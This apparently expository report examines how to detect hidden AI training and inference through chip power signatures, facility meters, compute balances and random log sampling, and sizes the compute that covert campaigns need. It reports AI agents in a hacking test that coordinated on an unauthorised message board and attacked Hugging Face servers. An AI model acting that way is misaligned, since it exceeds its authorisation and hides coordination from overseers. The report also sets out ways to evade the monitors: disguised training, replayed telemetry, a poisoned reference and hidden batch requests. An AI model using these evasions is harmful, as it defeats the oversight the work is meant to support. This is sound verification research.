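A classifier needs labelled examples of both forbidden and permitted work. Rahman, Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp all used random forests, which are large sets of decision trees that vote on the answer. The forest first predicts whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, then predicts whether that work is training or inference.

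Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of windows, the short stretches of recording that it judges one at a time. When they left one type of GPU out of the fitting data and tested the classifier on that type, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 per cent. A verifier could therefore use the classifier on new types of chip without having examples from them.

Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that they had left out of the fitting data, compared with the 55 per cent they would have got by labelling every recording "training". Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier may not need an instrument as fast as theirs.

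Both classifiers did worse on kinds of disguised training that were missing from the data used to fit them. Rahman and Tajdari's detected 43 to 87 per cent of such training in the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected at least 99 per cent for three kinds of disguise and 48 to 88 per cent for a fourth. An extra test for the dip in power during the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the test's threshold so that it relabelled none of their ordinary recordings of inference or non-AI work, so its lack of extra false alarms on those recordings is by design. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

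The telemetry results hold only if the operator cannot alter the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could replay telemetry from a permitted job while running another, and a better classifier would not help against this. An external meter registers power that the chip's telemetry leaves out. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs.

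### A signature check fitted to permitted work

A signature check needs no examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart proposed that an inspector get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are running an approved job, and record their power use as a baseline. The inspector would then need only the power readings to look for departures from that baseline. Kimpson argues that this is harder to evade than a classifier, because hidden work has to resemble the specific declared job rather than just look sufficiently unlike training.

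Kimpson tested the idea with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random values of their measured features. A window that differs from the others ends up alone after few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5 per cent of windows in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold, so a single odd window could not trigger one.

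The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows in every group of disguised training, although Kimpson had not fitted it to any of them. A continuous test included 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden among declared inference. Kimpson counted all 188 as detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds, but an alarm was already active when 47 of them began.

A classifier fitted to data from the same chip, including its declared work, also found all 188 episodes. Classifiers became unreliable when the declared work was absent from the data they were fitted to. Kimpson fitted one to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, including the disguised ones, and it labelled every window of his declared prefill (prompt processing) as training. A verifier that used it on a commercial service would get false alarms whenever a chip processed prompts.

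An alarm from the classifier means that the work resembles training, whereas an alarm from the signature check means only that the work does not resemble the declaration. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the signature check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time and the classifier never was. The signature check is therefore better suited to an organisation that wants to find any undeclared use, but someone has to investigate the cause of each alarm.

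### Loud and silent failure

The signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work. Kimpson's reference has two parts. The fit defines what normal work looks like, and the threshold set determines how unusual a window must be before the check flags it. An error in either part can make the check fail.

If a declared workload is missing from both parts, the check flags honest work as unfamiliar. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged every window of it. When the reference contained only decode, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell from the alarms that something is wrong and complete the reference.

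The check fails silently when a workload is in the data used to set its threshold but missing from the data used to fit it. With a complete reference, the threshold was 0.629, and training scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson then fitted the check to decode alone but kept idle time in the threshold data. Idle time looked unusual and got high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of all the hidden training in the test. The check missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier could not distinguish this result from that of an honest machine.

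An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the verifier records the reference. Training in the data used to fit the check becomes part of what the check accepts as normal, and training in the data used to set the threshold raises that threshold. In Kimpson's tests, contamination of a few per cent of the reference was enough to hide some kinds of training.

The verifier can check for silent failures by running known training as a positive control and confirming that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, while the monitor with the threshold of 0.786 flagged 0.17 per cent. However, a slightly raised threshold can miss well-hidden training while still catching obvious training, so the control has to resemble declared work about as closely as the hidden training would. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the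 recordings and spread them over several days. A monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of decode flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days.

Kimpson compares the reference to the template in nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors measure one warhead and check others against it. The difficulty there is proving that the first warhead is genuine.

### One meter for a whole data centre

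A probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment and access. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of large training runs in the power use of a whole facility. The rhythm varies slightly because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A test for a single fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second.

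Their own detector follows the drift. It divides the meter reading into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the others in that frame. It then searches for the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score:

**score = average prominence of the chosen frequencies − penalty for jumps between frames**

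A training run scores high because one frequency, which drifts slowly, stands out for the whole run. Simulated inference scores low because the mix of requests in a batch keeps changing and decode has no lasting periodic pattern.

The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without a large training run. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Billing meters are far too slow because they usually total energy over many minutes. The most effective disguise hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, however, the detector caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 per cent per run. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more computation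 to reach the same result.

These figures describe simulated power. The simulation of training uses published measurements of rhythm and power swings, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with a real service. In a separate test, they simulated five loads that had a regular rhythm but did not train a model. Each of three decision rules classed at least 97 per cent of each load's traces as training. One of the five loads was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, so a company that processes documents in large, regular batches might set off a false alarm every day.

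### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable for a single chip. If every chip in a large cluster had its own probe and the same false-alarm rate, the total would be:

**100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours = about 11,400 alarms an hour**

If the 21 chips from the earlier example were running hidden training and each set off an alarm, an investigator would have to find those 21 alarms among more than 11,000 false alarms raised in the same hour.

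The measured rate is also very uncertain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came during that time. It ran declared decode for only 28.5 minutes, with no alarms. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during decode could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 100,000 chips generating text all day would raise 630,000 alarms an hour. If idle time and decode had the same rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours would be consistent with about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour across the cluster. The test day included no prefill, so the false-alarm rate for reading prompts is unknown.

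Much longer tests would narrow the range. If a monitor raises no alarms in T chip-hours, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/T at 95 per cent confidence. To show that 100,000 chips would produce at most one false alarm a day, a verifier would need about 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm. The cluster would accumulate that many chip-hours in three days, but the verifier would have to know that nobody was hiding work during those days.

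Classifiers have the same problem. If a classifier wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of 30-second windows, 100,000 chips that never train would produce about 367,000 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari note that a verifier can reduce this number by raising the threshold, but would then miss more training.

Combining alarms helps if hidden work runs for a long time or on several chips. An all-day training job would keep its chips in alarm, whereas Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for less than 0.1 per cent of idle time. A verifier could also investigate only when several chips in one server raise an alarm together. If each chip raised a false alarm once every 8.8 hours on average, independently of the others, requiring three of a server's eight chips to raise one in the same minute would cut false alarms from 11,400 an hour to about seven a day. But a software update or temperature change could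 trigger false alarms on all eight chips at once, and the rule would miss hidden work on only one or two chips.

With a single facility meter, the verifier runs one test instead of 100,000, so false alarms do not multiply. If 1 per cent of five-minute windows gave a false alarm, there would be about three a day. Running a new day-long test each day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would produce about one false alarm every three years, provided that the facility's normal load resembles the simulation. A single meter is less suitable for finding small jobs, since the simulated training run used 90 per cent of the facility's peak computing power.

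### Hidden inference

All four studies treat inference as permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari count it as innocent, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector must distinguish training from it. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only forward passes similar to prefill, with no decode. Kimpson's signature check accepts both decode and prefill as declared work, and the facility study treats inference as the data centre's normal state.

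Of these experiments, the one in which Kimpson left prefill out of the reference came closest to testing for hidden inference. The check flagged every window, so it can recognise a kind of inference that the operator has not declared. But a real service has to declare both prefill and decode. Hidden requests to the same model would use the same weights and operations, so they should resemble the reference. Kimpson's features and those of Gargiulo and Kulp describe the shape of the current and ignore its absolute size, so neither detector would register the increase if hidden requests made a serving chip draw somewhat more power in the same pattern.

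Hidden inference might stand out if it used a different model from the one customers use. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites an attack, Energon, that identified a language model's family and some of its design settings from GPU power and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* (2026) separated types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but that collecting the detailed chip readings it needs made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Neither approach would help if the hidden inference used the same frontier model as the customers.

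The detectors could still help to check two other terms in the balance, the first of which is idle time. Kimpson's decode-only check flagged every window of idle time, which suggests that idle time and decode are easy to tell apart. A verifier with a reference for idle time alone could probably detect inference on a chip that the operator lists as free. The complete reference would not detect this inference, because it accepts decode at any time.

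The reviewer also subtracts training hours from the residual, so an operator could hide inference by entering it in the scheduler as a training job. A classifier that separates training from inference might expose the false label. However, these studies tested only disguises meant to hide training, so nobody knows how well the classifiers would detect inference disguised as training. Some real training jobs also include long periods of inference, for example when a model is trained on its own attempts at tasks, and power readings would not show whether that inference was part of training or served a user.

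None of these experiments applies to hidden requests that share a batch with declared ones, because the chip is already declared to be running inference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists unreported requests in a batch among the ways to hide computation, and tries to detect them by checking the model's outputs instead of power use.

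## How much computation a covert campaign needs

Sigma and beta describe how much hidden use a reviewer could miss. To judge whether that is too much, the reviewer needs a "significant quantity" for inference, meaning enough computation that somebody could carry out a harmful project with it. Nuclear inspectors start from the physics of a bomb, but for inference the best available starting point is the number of tokens that models have used on comparable work, converted into chip time.

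### From tokens to accelerator-hours

The conversion needs one rate for reading and another for writing:

**accelerator-hours = millions of tokens read × 0.030 + millions of tokens written × 0.150**

Both rates come from DeepSeek's averages for one day, when the cache supplied 56 per cent of the input. The reading rate for text that is not in the cache is 0.069.

Token prices give a second estimate, which is useful because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size or throughput of their models. Assuming an accelerator-hour costs $2 and the seller isn't making a loss, a dollar's worth of tokens takes at most half an accelerator-hour.

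### An automated network intrusion

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its test The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a command line to work through a task, has to take over the network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

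Most of the tokens in a 100-million-token agent run are repeated input. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together against its token limit. For a programming test, it equates 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. A model rarely writes that much in one turn, so nearly all of it must be the task history, which the agent resends with every request. At that rate, 100 million tokens last about 1,560 turns. If the model writes a little over 1,000 tokens per turn, it writes about 2 million in total and reads about 98 million.

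At DeepSeek's rates, such a run takes 3.3 accelerator-hours. It could take as little as 0.6 accelerator-hours if the cache held all the repeated text and the chips processed only 5 million new tokens. Neither figure accounts for long histories also slowing down decode.

The prices imply a wider range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about 85 dollars for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 46 dollars for GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. At 2 dollars per accelerator-hour, the runs would use at most 43, 23 and 0.6 accelerator-hours, respectively. None of the four models finished the attack in these tests, and AISI gives no price for a Mythos run, which may have cost more.

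Counting failed runs, an attacker who succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts needs an average of 3.3 runs per success, or between 11 and 140 accelerator-hours. The lower figure uses DeepSeek's rates and the upper uses the Opus price. One chip could do the lower amount overnight. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also started the agent inside the network, so getting in would take additional work.

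### What two real campaigns used

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, the model took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the results.

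Anthropic's account gives no token count, but it describes peak activity of thousands of requests, at several per second, with the model taking in far more data than it wrote. Suppose the peak consisted of 5,000 requests at five per second, each reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500. It would have lasted 17 minutes and occupied about 28 chips, using 8 accelerator-hours. The whole campaign must have used more. If each of the 30 targets took ten runs of 100 million tokens each, the campaign would have used 30 billion tokens and 980 accelerator-hours, or up to 12,750 accelerator-hours based on the price of Opus.

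The second case is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

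METR says only that the agents' transcripts were "often many millions of tokens" long, and OpenAI redacted some quantities before publication. If the average was 10 million, 1,200 transcripts contained 12 billion tokens. Processing each token once would take 830 accelerator-hours if the agents had read all of them and 1,800 if they had written all of them. That is 7 to 15 chips running continuously for the five days after the board appeared. The true number could be several times higher, because most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes only as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", whose size is also undisclosed.

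Even an exact balance would have shown nothing unusual here, because the agents were part of an authorised test and their chip time counted as declared work.

The investigation may have used far more tokens than the attack. If so, a reviewer who saw only the totals would have picked out the investigators. METR estimates that its three investigators spent about $400,000 in credits on AI analysis of the data, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the 85 cents per million tokens implied by AISI's Opus runs, $400,000 would buy 470 billion tokens, about 40 times the 12 billion assumed for the transcripts.

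### Four campaigns compared

The table below estimates the significant quantity for four kinds of campaign. The volumes are assumptions, although the first row takes its run length from AISI and its number of targets from Anthropic. All rows use DeepSeek's rates, and the surveillance row uses the rate for uncached text. The last column gives the sigma that a service the size of DeepSeek's, with 1,814 chips, would need to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the campaign in a balance covering its full duration.

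| Campaign | Tokens read | Tokens written | Accelerator-hours | Average chips | Sigma needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: 30 targets, ten runs each, over 10 days | 29 billion | 0.6 billion | 980 | 4 | 0.07% |
| Influence operation: 10,000 accounts, 20 posts a day each, for 90 days | 36 billion | 1.8 billion | 1,400 | 0.6 | 0.01% |
| Surveillance: messages of 100 million people, for 90 days | 9 trillion | 180 billion | 647,000 | 300 | 5% |
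| Strategic advice: 5 people, 20 questions a day each, for 180 days | 0.9 billion | 0.09 billion | 41 | 0.01 | 0.0002% |

For each post, the influence operation processes 2,000 tokens of conversation and generates 100. Even if it posted ten times as often, it would need only about six chips, so an operation of this kind is more likely to run short of convincing accounts than of computation.

Surveillance needs so much more computation because the model has to read every message. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens of messages per person per day and a 20-token verdict on each person. On a service of DeepSeek's size, the closely calibrated balance, with a sigma of 3.4 per cent, would detect this campaign. However, a surveillance agency would probably not use a frontier model for the first pass. If a small model that needs a tenth of the chip time did all the reading, the campaign would occupy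 30 chips and detection would require a sigma of 0.5 per cent.

The advisers' model reads 50,000 tokens of documents for each question and writes 5,000 in reply. Six months of this takes less than two days on a single chip. If the model needed 100 times as much computation per token, it would still keep only one chip busy, which is too little to detect by comparing any compute or energy total against the logs.

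### A thousand agents on two fleets

Much of the concern about covert use involves many copies of a model working at once. Suppose 1,000 hidden agents each write 50 tokens a second. Together they write 50,000 a second, or 4.3 billion a day. A node writes 14,800 a second, so the agents need 3.4 nodes, or 27 chips. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the reviewer then needs:

**sigma = hidden chips ÷ (3.29 × chips in the fleet)**

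In a fleet of 100,000 chips, the agents use 0.027 per cent of capacity, and reliable detection requires a sigma of about 0.008 per cent. That is more than 400 times smaller than the 3.4 per cent estimated for close calibration. In a fleet of 1,814 chips, the same agents use 1.5 per cent of capacity, and a sigma of 0.45 per cent is enough, which is more than seven times smaller than the estimate for close calibration but within the range that the IAEA considers achievable for making plutonium fuel.

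The number of hidden agents is the same in both cases, but they are harder to detect at the larger company because a relative error of 1 per cent covers 1,000 chips there, compared with 18 at the smaller company.

The figure of 27 chips depends on several assumptions:

| Change to the example | Average chips | Sigma needed, 1,814 chips | Sigma needed, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.45% | 0.008% |
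| Agents read 49 tokens for each one they write | 293 | 4.9% | 0.09% |
| Model needs ten times the chip time | 270 | 4.5% | 0.08% |
| Smaller derivative needs a tenth of the chip time | 2.7 | 0.05% | 0.0008% |
| Agents work for one hour, in a daily balance | 1.1 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| One day's work spread over a 30-day balance | 0.9 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |

The computation agents use for reading helps the reviewer most. In the estimated 100-million-token run, agents read 49 tokens for each one they write, which multiplies the computation they need by more than ten. But an operator with a good cache can avoid most of this extra computation. If the chips process only two new tokens for each one written, the agents need 52 chips instead of 293. Agents also write nothing while they wait for programs to run.

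How many chips the agents need also depends on the type of chip. At the slower speed in SemiAnalysis's comparison, close to 50 tokens per second per user, they would need about 90 H100s but only 8 GB200 chips.

A smaller derivative is a cheaper model trained to imitate a larger one. How much capability a hidden campaign would lose by using one depends on the task. GLM-5.2 got as far in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 at roughly half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much per run as Opus 4.5, but it fell behind even Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. On narrower tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The cheaper model may therefore do just as well on routine parts of a campaign.

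A one-hour burst is too small to detect in the day's total, but an hourly balance would show it as 1.5 per cent of the smaller fleet. Slow use is a small share of the total in every period, and balancing over a longer period helps little if the error in chip time per token persists from day to day.

### What fits inside a 1 per cent sigma

The same calculation can start from the accuracy of the balance. With a sigma of 1 per cent, the reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of detecting hidden use once it reaches 3.3 per cent of the fleet. The next table gives the amount of hidden use at the 95 per cent point for sigmas of 1 and 3.4 per cent. It assumes that the whole fleet serves customers and that the person hiding the work cannot offset it by making declared work use less energy or chip time.

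| Fleet | Sigma | Hidden chips | Tokens written per day | Agents, writing only | Agents that also read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,814 chips | 1% | 60 | 9.5 billion | 2,200 | 200 |
| 1,814 chips | 3.4% | 203 | 32 billion | 7,500 | 690 |
| 100,000 chips | 1% | 3,290 | 526 billion | 122,000 | 11,200 |
| 100,000 chips | 3.4% | 11,200 | 1.8 trillion | 414,000 | 38,200 |

The last column again assumes 49 tokens read for each one written. DeepSeek's models generated 168 billion tokens for all users on the day the company described. A company with 100,000 chips and a 1 per cent sigma could miss a hidden service producing up to three times as much text. Even with the heavier reading, it could miss more than 11,000 agents, about nine times as many as used the message board in July.

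### Smaller balance areas

Because sigma grows with the fleet, an obvious remedy is to divide the fleet. Suppose a company splits 100,000 chips into 1,000 balance areas of 100 chips, each with a sigma of 1 per cent, or one chip. If all 27 hidden chips are in one area, its residual is 27 sigma, and the reviewer would almost certainly notice it.

The reviewer now runs 1,000 tests a day, and the usual threshold of 1.645 sigma would give about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent a day, the reviewer has to raise the threshold to about 3.9 sigma. The smallest reliably detectable use in one area is then 5.5 chips, a large improvement on 3,290, but only if the hidden work stays in one area. If somebody spreads it over 27 areas, using one chip in each, the chance of an alarm anywhere in the fleet rises only from 5 to about 10 per cent.

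Adding up the residuals of all the areas would help detect a campaign spread across them if the areas' errors were independent. The sigma of the total would be about 32 chips, and the reviewer could reliably detect 104 hidden chips anywhere in the fleet. But if every area uses the same wrong estimate of chip time per token, the errors add up in full, and the detection limit is 3,290 chips again. Calibrating each area separately would reduce this shared error but require many more tests. Small areas may also have a larger relative sigma than big ones, since they average over fewer requests.

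Every transfer of work between balance areas adds another measurement, whether a request moves from prefill to decode nodes or a node switches from serving to research. The 480 misplaced accelerator-hours in the earlier DeepSeek example were about 1 per cent of the whole service's daily accelerator-hours. If the 20 nodes involved formed their own balance area, the same error would be 12.5 per cent of that area's daily total, enough to set off an alarm even with no hidden work.

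Errors of this kind cancel in the fleet's total, because one area's gain is another's loss, but they remain in each area's balance. Somebody hiding work in one area could therefore explain the excess as a transfer from another. To check this, the reviewer would have to match the two areas' records of each transfer, much as nuclear inspectors compare what one plant ships with what the next receives.

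It therefore makes sense to draw boundaries where little work crosses them, such as around a cluster that serves a single model or around chips set aside as spares. Spare chips are the easiest to check because they should be doing no work. The reviewer doesn't need to estimate the chip time per token, and trustworthy telemetry would show 27 busy chips. The drawback is that the operator can no longer move work freely to any idle machine.

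### When a few tokens do great harm

One objection to the whole idea of a significant quantity for inference is that a million tokens can be worthless or disastrous depending on their content, whereas any 8 kilograms of suitable plutonium could go into a bomb. In the table of campaigns, the surveillance uses almost 16,000 times as many accelerator-hours as the strategic advice, but it would be hard to argue that surveillance is that much more serious than helping five people seize power.

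Measured data from hacking tests show the same problem. AISI's suite of narrower hacking tasks includes six that it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At DeepSeek's rates, one chip processes 2.5 million tokens in about five minutes, assuming the same mix of reading and writing as before. Someone who needs only one working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) may not need a campaign.

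There is also no threshold comparable to a critical mass. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. An attacker who can retry freely would need about 40 million tokens per success with the short runs and up to 167 million with the long ones. Short runs therefore use less computation per success, but an attacker who expects defenders to notice the first failure would choose a long run. The significant quantity depends on which of these attackers the reviewer has in mind.

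The computation a campaign needs also changes as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, including hacking. The newer models also solved harder tasks, often by using larger budgets. The computation needed for a given attack can therefore fall while the most ambitious attacks use more than before. If an organisation fixed its significant quantity for several years, the figure would soon be wrong.

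The objection rules out a single number for all campaigns, but a number for each kind can still be useful. The IAEA likewise sets different quantities for different materials. Within one kind, computation grows with reach. Reading the messages of twice as many people takes about twice the chip time, and attacking 3,000 organisations takes far more than attacking 30. A company could decide that its balance must detect surveillance of 100 million people, which would require a sigma of 5 per cent on 1,814 chips or 0.09 per cent on 100,000. To detect advice given to a handful of people, the company would need a method that does not depend on the size of the residual.

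## Checking random slices of machine time against the log

A verifier looking for a campaign as small as advice to five people can check individual moments instead of totals. It picks a chip and a second at random, and the operator has to produce the log entries for what the chip was doing then. If the chip was working and no entry matches the work, the verifier has found unlogged use, however small its share of the month's total.

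The verifier has to draw its random samples from machine time, not from the log. If it sampled log entries, it could confirm that every one is genuine and still miss a request that nobody recorded. It can make a complete list of machine time by counting the chips and the seconds in the period. The operator also has to commit to its records before the draw, for instance by giving the verifier a hash of each hour's log. Otherwise it could add a missing entry after learning which slices were drawn.

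### How many checks

If hidden work takes up a share f of machine time, one random check misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit:

**(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

For small shares this is close to 3 ÷ f. The thousand hidden agents in the earlier example used 27 of 100,000 chips, so f is 0.027 per cent and n is about 11,100. On a fleet of 1,814 chips, the four campaigns from the previous section would need:

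| Campaign | Share of machine time | Checks in total | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 90 days | 16.5% | 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| Intrusion, 10 days | 0.23% | 1,330 | 133 |
| Influence operation, 90 days | 0.036% | 8,400 | 93 |
| Strategic advice, 180 days | 0.0005% | 573,000 | 3,200 |

A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 55 times as many checks for each of the three smaller campaigns. Fleet size is still a problem for sampling, but a company can deal with it by making more checks. It doesn't matter whether the hidden work runs in one burst or a little every day, as long as the verifier samples evenly from the whole period.

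These numbers hold only if every check that lands on hidden work exposes it. If only half do, the verifier needs twice as many checks.

### False mismatches

In 11,100 checks the verifier can expect about three hits on the thousand agents. Some honest slices will fail too, because a server crashed before it saved its log, two clocks disagreed or a memory error changed a number. If the verifier wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false mismatch in the whole set, each honest check may fail with a probability of only:

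**0.05 ÷ 11,100 = about 4.5 in a million**

Just to show that a system is this reliable, the verifier would need to run about 670,000 checks on honest machine time without a mismatch, by the rule used earlier for alarms.

With a false-mismatch rate of 1 per cent, the same 11,100 checks would produce about 111 false mismatches alongside the three real ones. The verifier could compare the number of mismatches with the number it normally gets. If a is the usual rate, reliable detection then takes:

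**n = (3.29 ÷ f)² × a × (1 − a)**

For the thousand agents, this comes to about 1.5 million checks. The usual rate must also be very stable, because systematic error is again a problem. A software update that raised the rate from 1.00 to 1.03 per cent would look the same as the thousand agents.

The verifier treats a mismatch as a reason for a closer check, such as searching backups for the missing entry or running the work again on the same type of chip. If the first check wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest slices, the second may wrongly fail about one in 2,200 of those. The second check has to use different evidence because repeating the same test would usually repeat the same error.

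### What accounts for a slice

Treaty proposals for compute accounting already contain parts of such a check. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chip activity, which the verifier would test by re-running some of the listed work in a second data centre that both sides trust. They say that, for most ways of classifying work, it is "non-trivial" to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. That argument is even harder to make for covert inference. The intrusion campaign's 980 accelerator-hours are only 0.23 per cent of what 1,814 chips provide in ten days, so the data centre would have to verify nearly all of its chip-hours.

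Baker and colleagues propose having physically secured chips re-run the declared work and check its compute use against the total from power meters and other sensors. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

Even an honest re-run does not show whether the chip did more than the declared work. To check that, the verifier has to compare how long the re-run takes with the length of the slice, which again leaves a residual, though on a smaller scale. If the declared work should fill 95 per cent of a second and the estimate has an error of 5 per cent, a hidden request that takes 2 per cent of the second goes unnoticed. Random slices are therefore much better at finding a chip that does only hidden work than at finding hidden requests on a chip that is also busy with declared work.

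This matters most when a machine processes requests in batches. Suppose it is answering 64 requests at once and the log contains only 63 of them. When the verifier asks what the machine was doing at that moment, the operator can present 63 genuine entries, and each will pass a re-run.

Cankaya tested whether the missing request would leave a trace in the other answers. Adding requests to a batch usually changed the rounding in the answer he was watching, but their content never did. An operator that ran a batch of 64 must therefore either report that size and name the 64th request, or report 63 and risk a mismatch. A mismatch isn't certain, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. Batch size had no effect on prefill for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek has released software for its V4 models that makes answers independent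 of batch size, which simplifies re-execution but removes the trace that an unreported request might have left.

The verifier therefore has to match such batches token by token. For each decoding step, the number of requests the machine processed must equal the number of tokens in the log, and the verifier must get the request count from a source other than the log. If the thousand agents took one of the 64 places in every batch they joined, they would be present on 1,728 chips instead of 27. About 170 random slices would be enough to land on one of those batches, but the verifier would still miss the agents if it stopped checking each batch at the first matching log entry.

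### Re-running inference despite rounding errors

Matching tokens also means confirming that the logged requests really ran. Rerunning them is an imperfect test because the same prompt does not always give the same answer. A computer rounds after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, and on a GPU that order varies with the batch size, the software and the type of chip. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to choose its most likely token every time.

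Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test that tolerates these differences. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, the serving software adds random noise, and the candidate with the highest result wins. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number for the random generator. If the log includes the seed, the verifier can add the same noise and calculate:

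**divergence = result for the verifier's own choice − result for the logged token**

The divergence is zero when the two tokens agree, which happened for over 98 per cent of tokens. When rounding causes a disagreement, the two candidates are usually almost tied and the divergence is small. The verifier averages the divergence over batches of many tokens and flags any batch whose average is too high.

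The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that the operator had run a version with parameters compressed to 4 bits. Detecting that only the stored intermediate results had been compressed to 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chip types, the test could not reliably detect a slight change in the randomness of the largest model's sampling. A variant that compares a compressed sample of the model's internal values needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But it cannot show that the model generated the text, because an operator could run any text through the model and record the values.

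The 4-bit result is the important one for detecting hidden use. An operator could answer customers with a version of the model that needs less compute and use the saved chip time for something else, or fill a gap in the log with text from a small model. Both would fail the test. A copy of an exchange that the full model had produced earlier would pass, so the verifier also has to look for duplicates, though real customers repeat themselves too.

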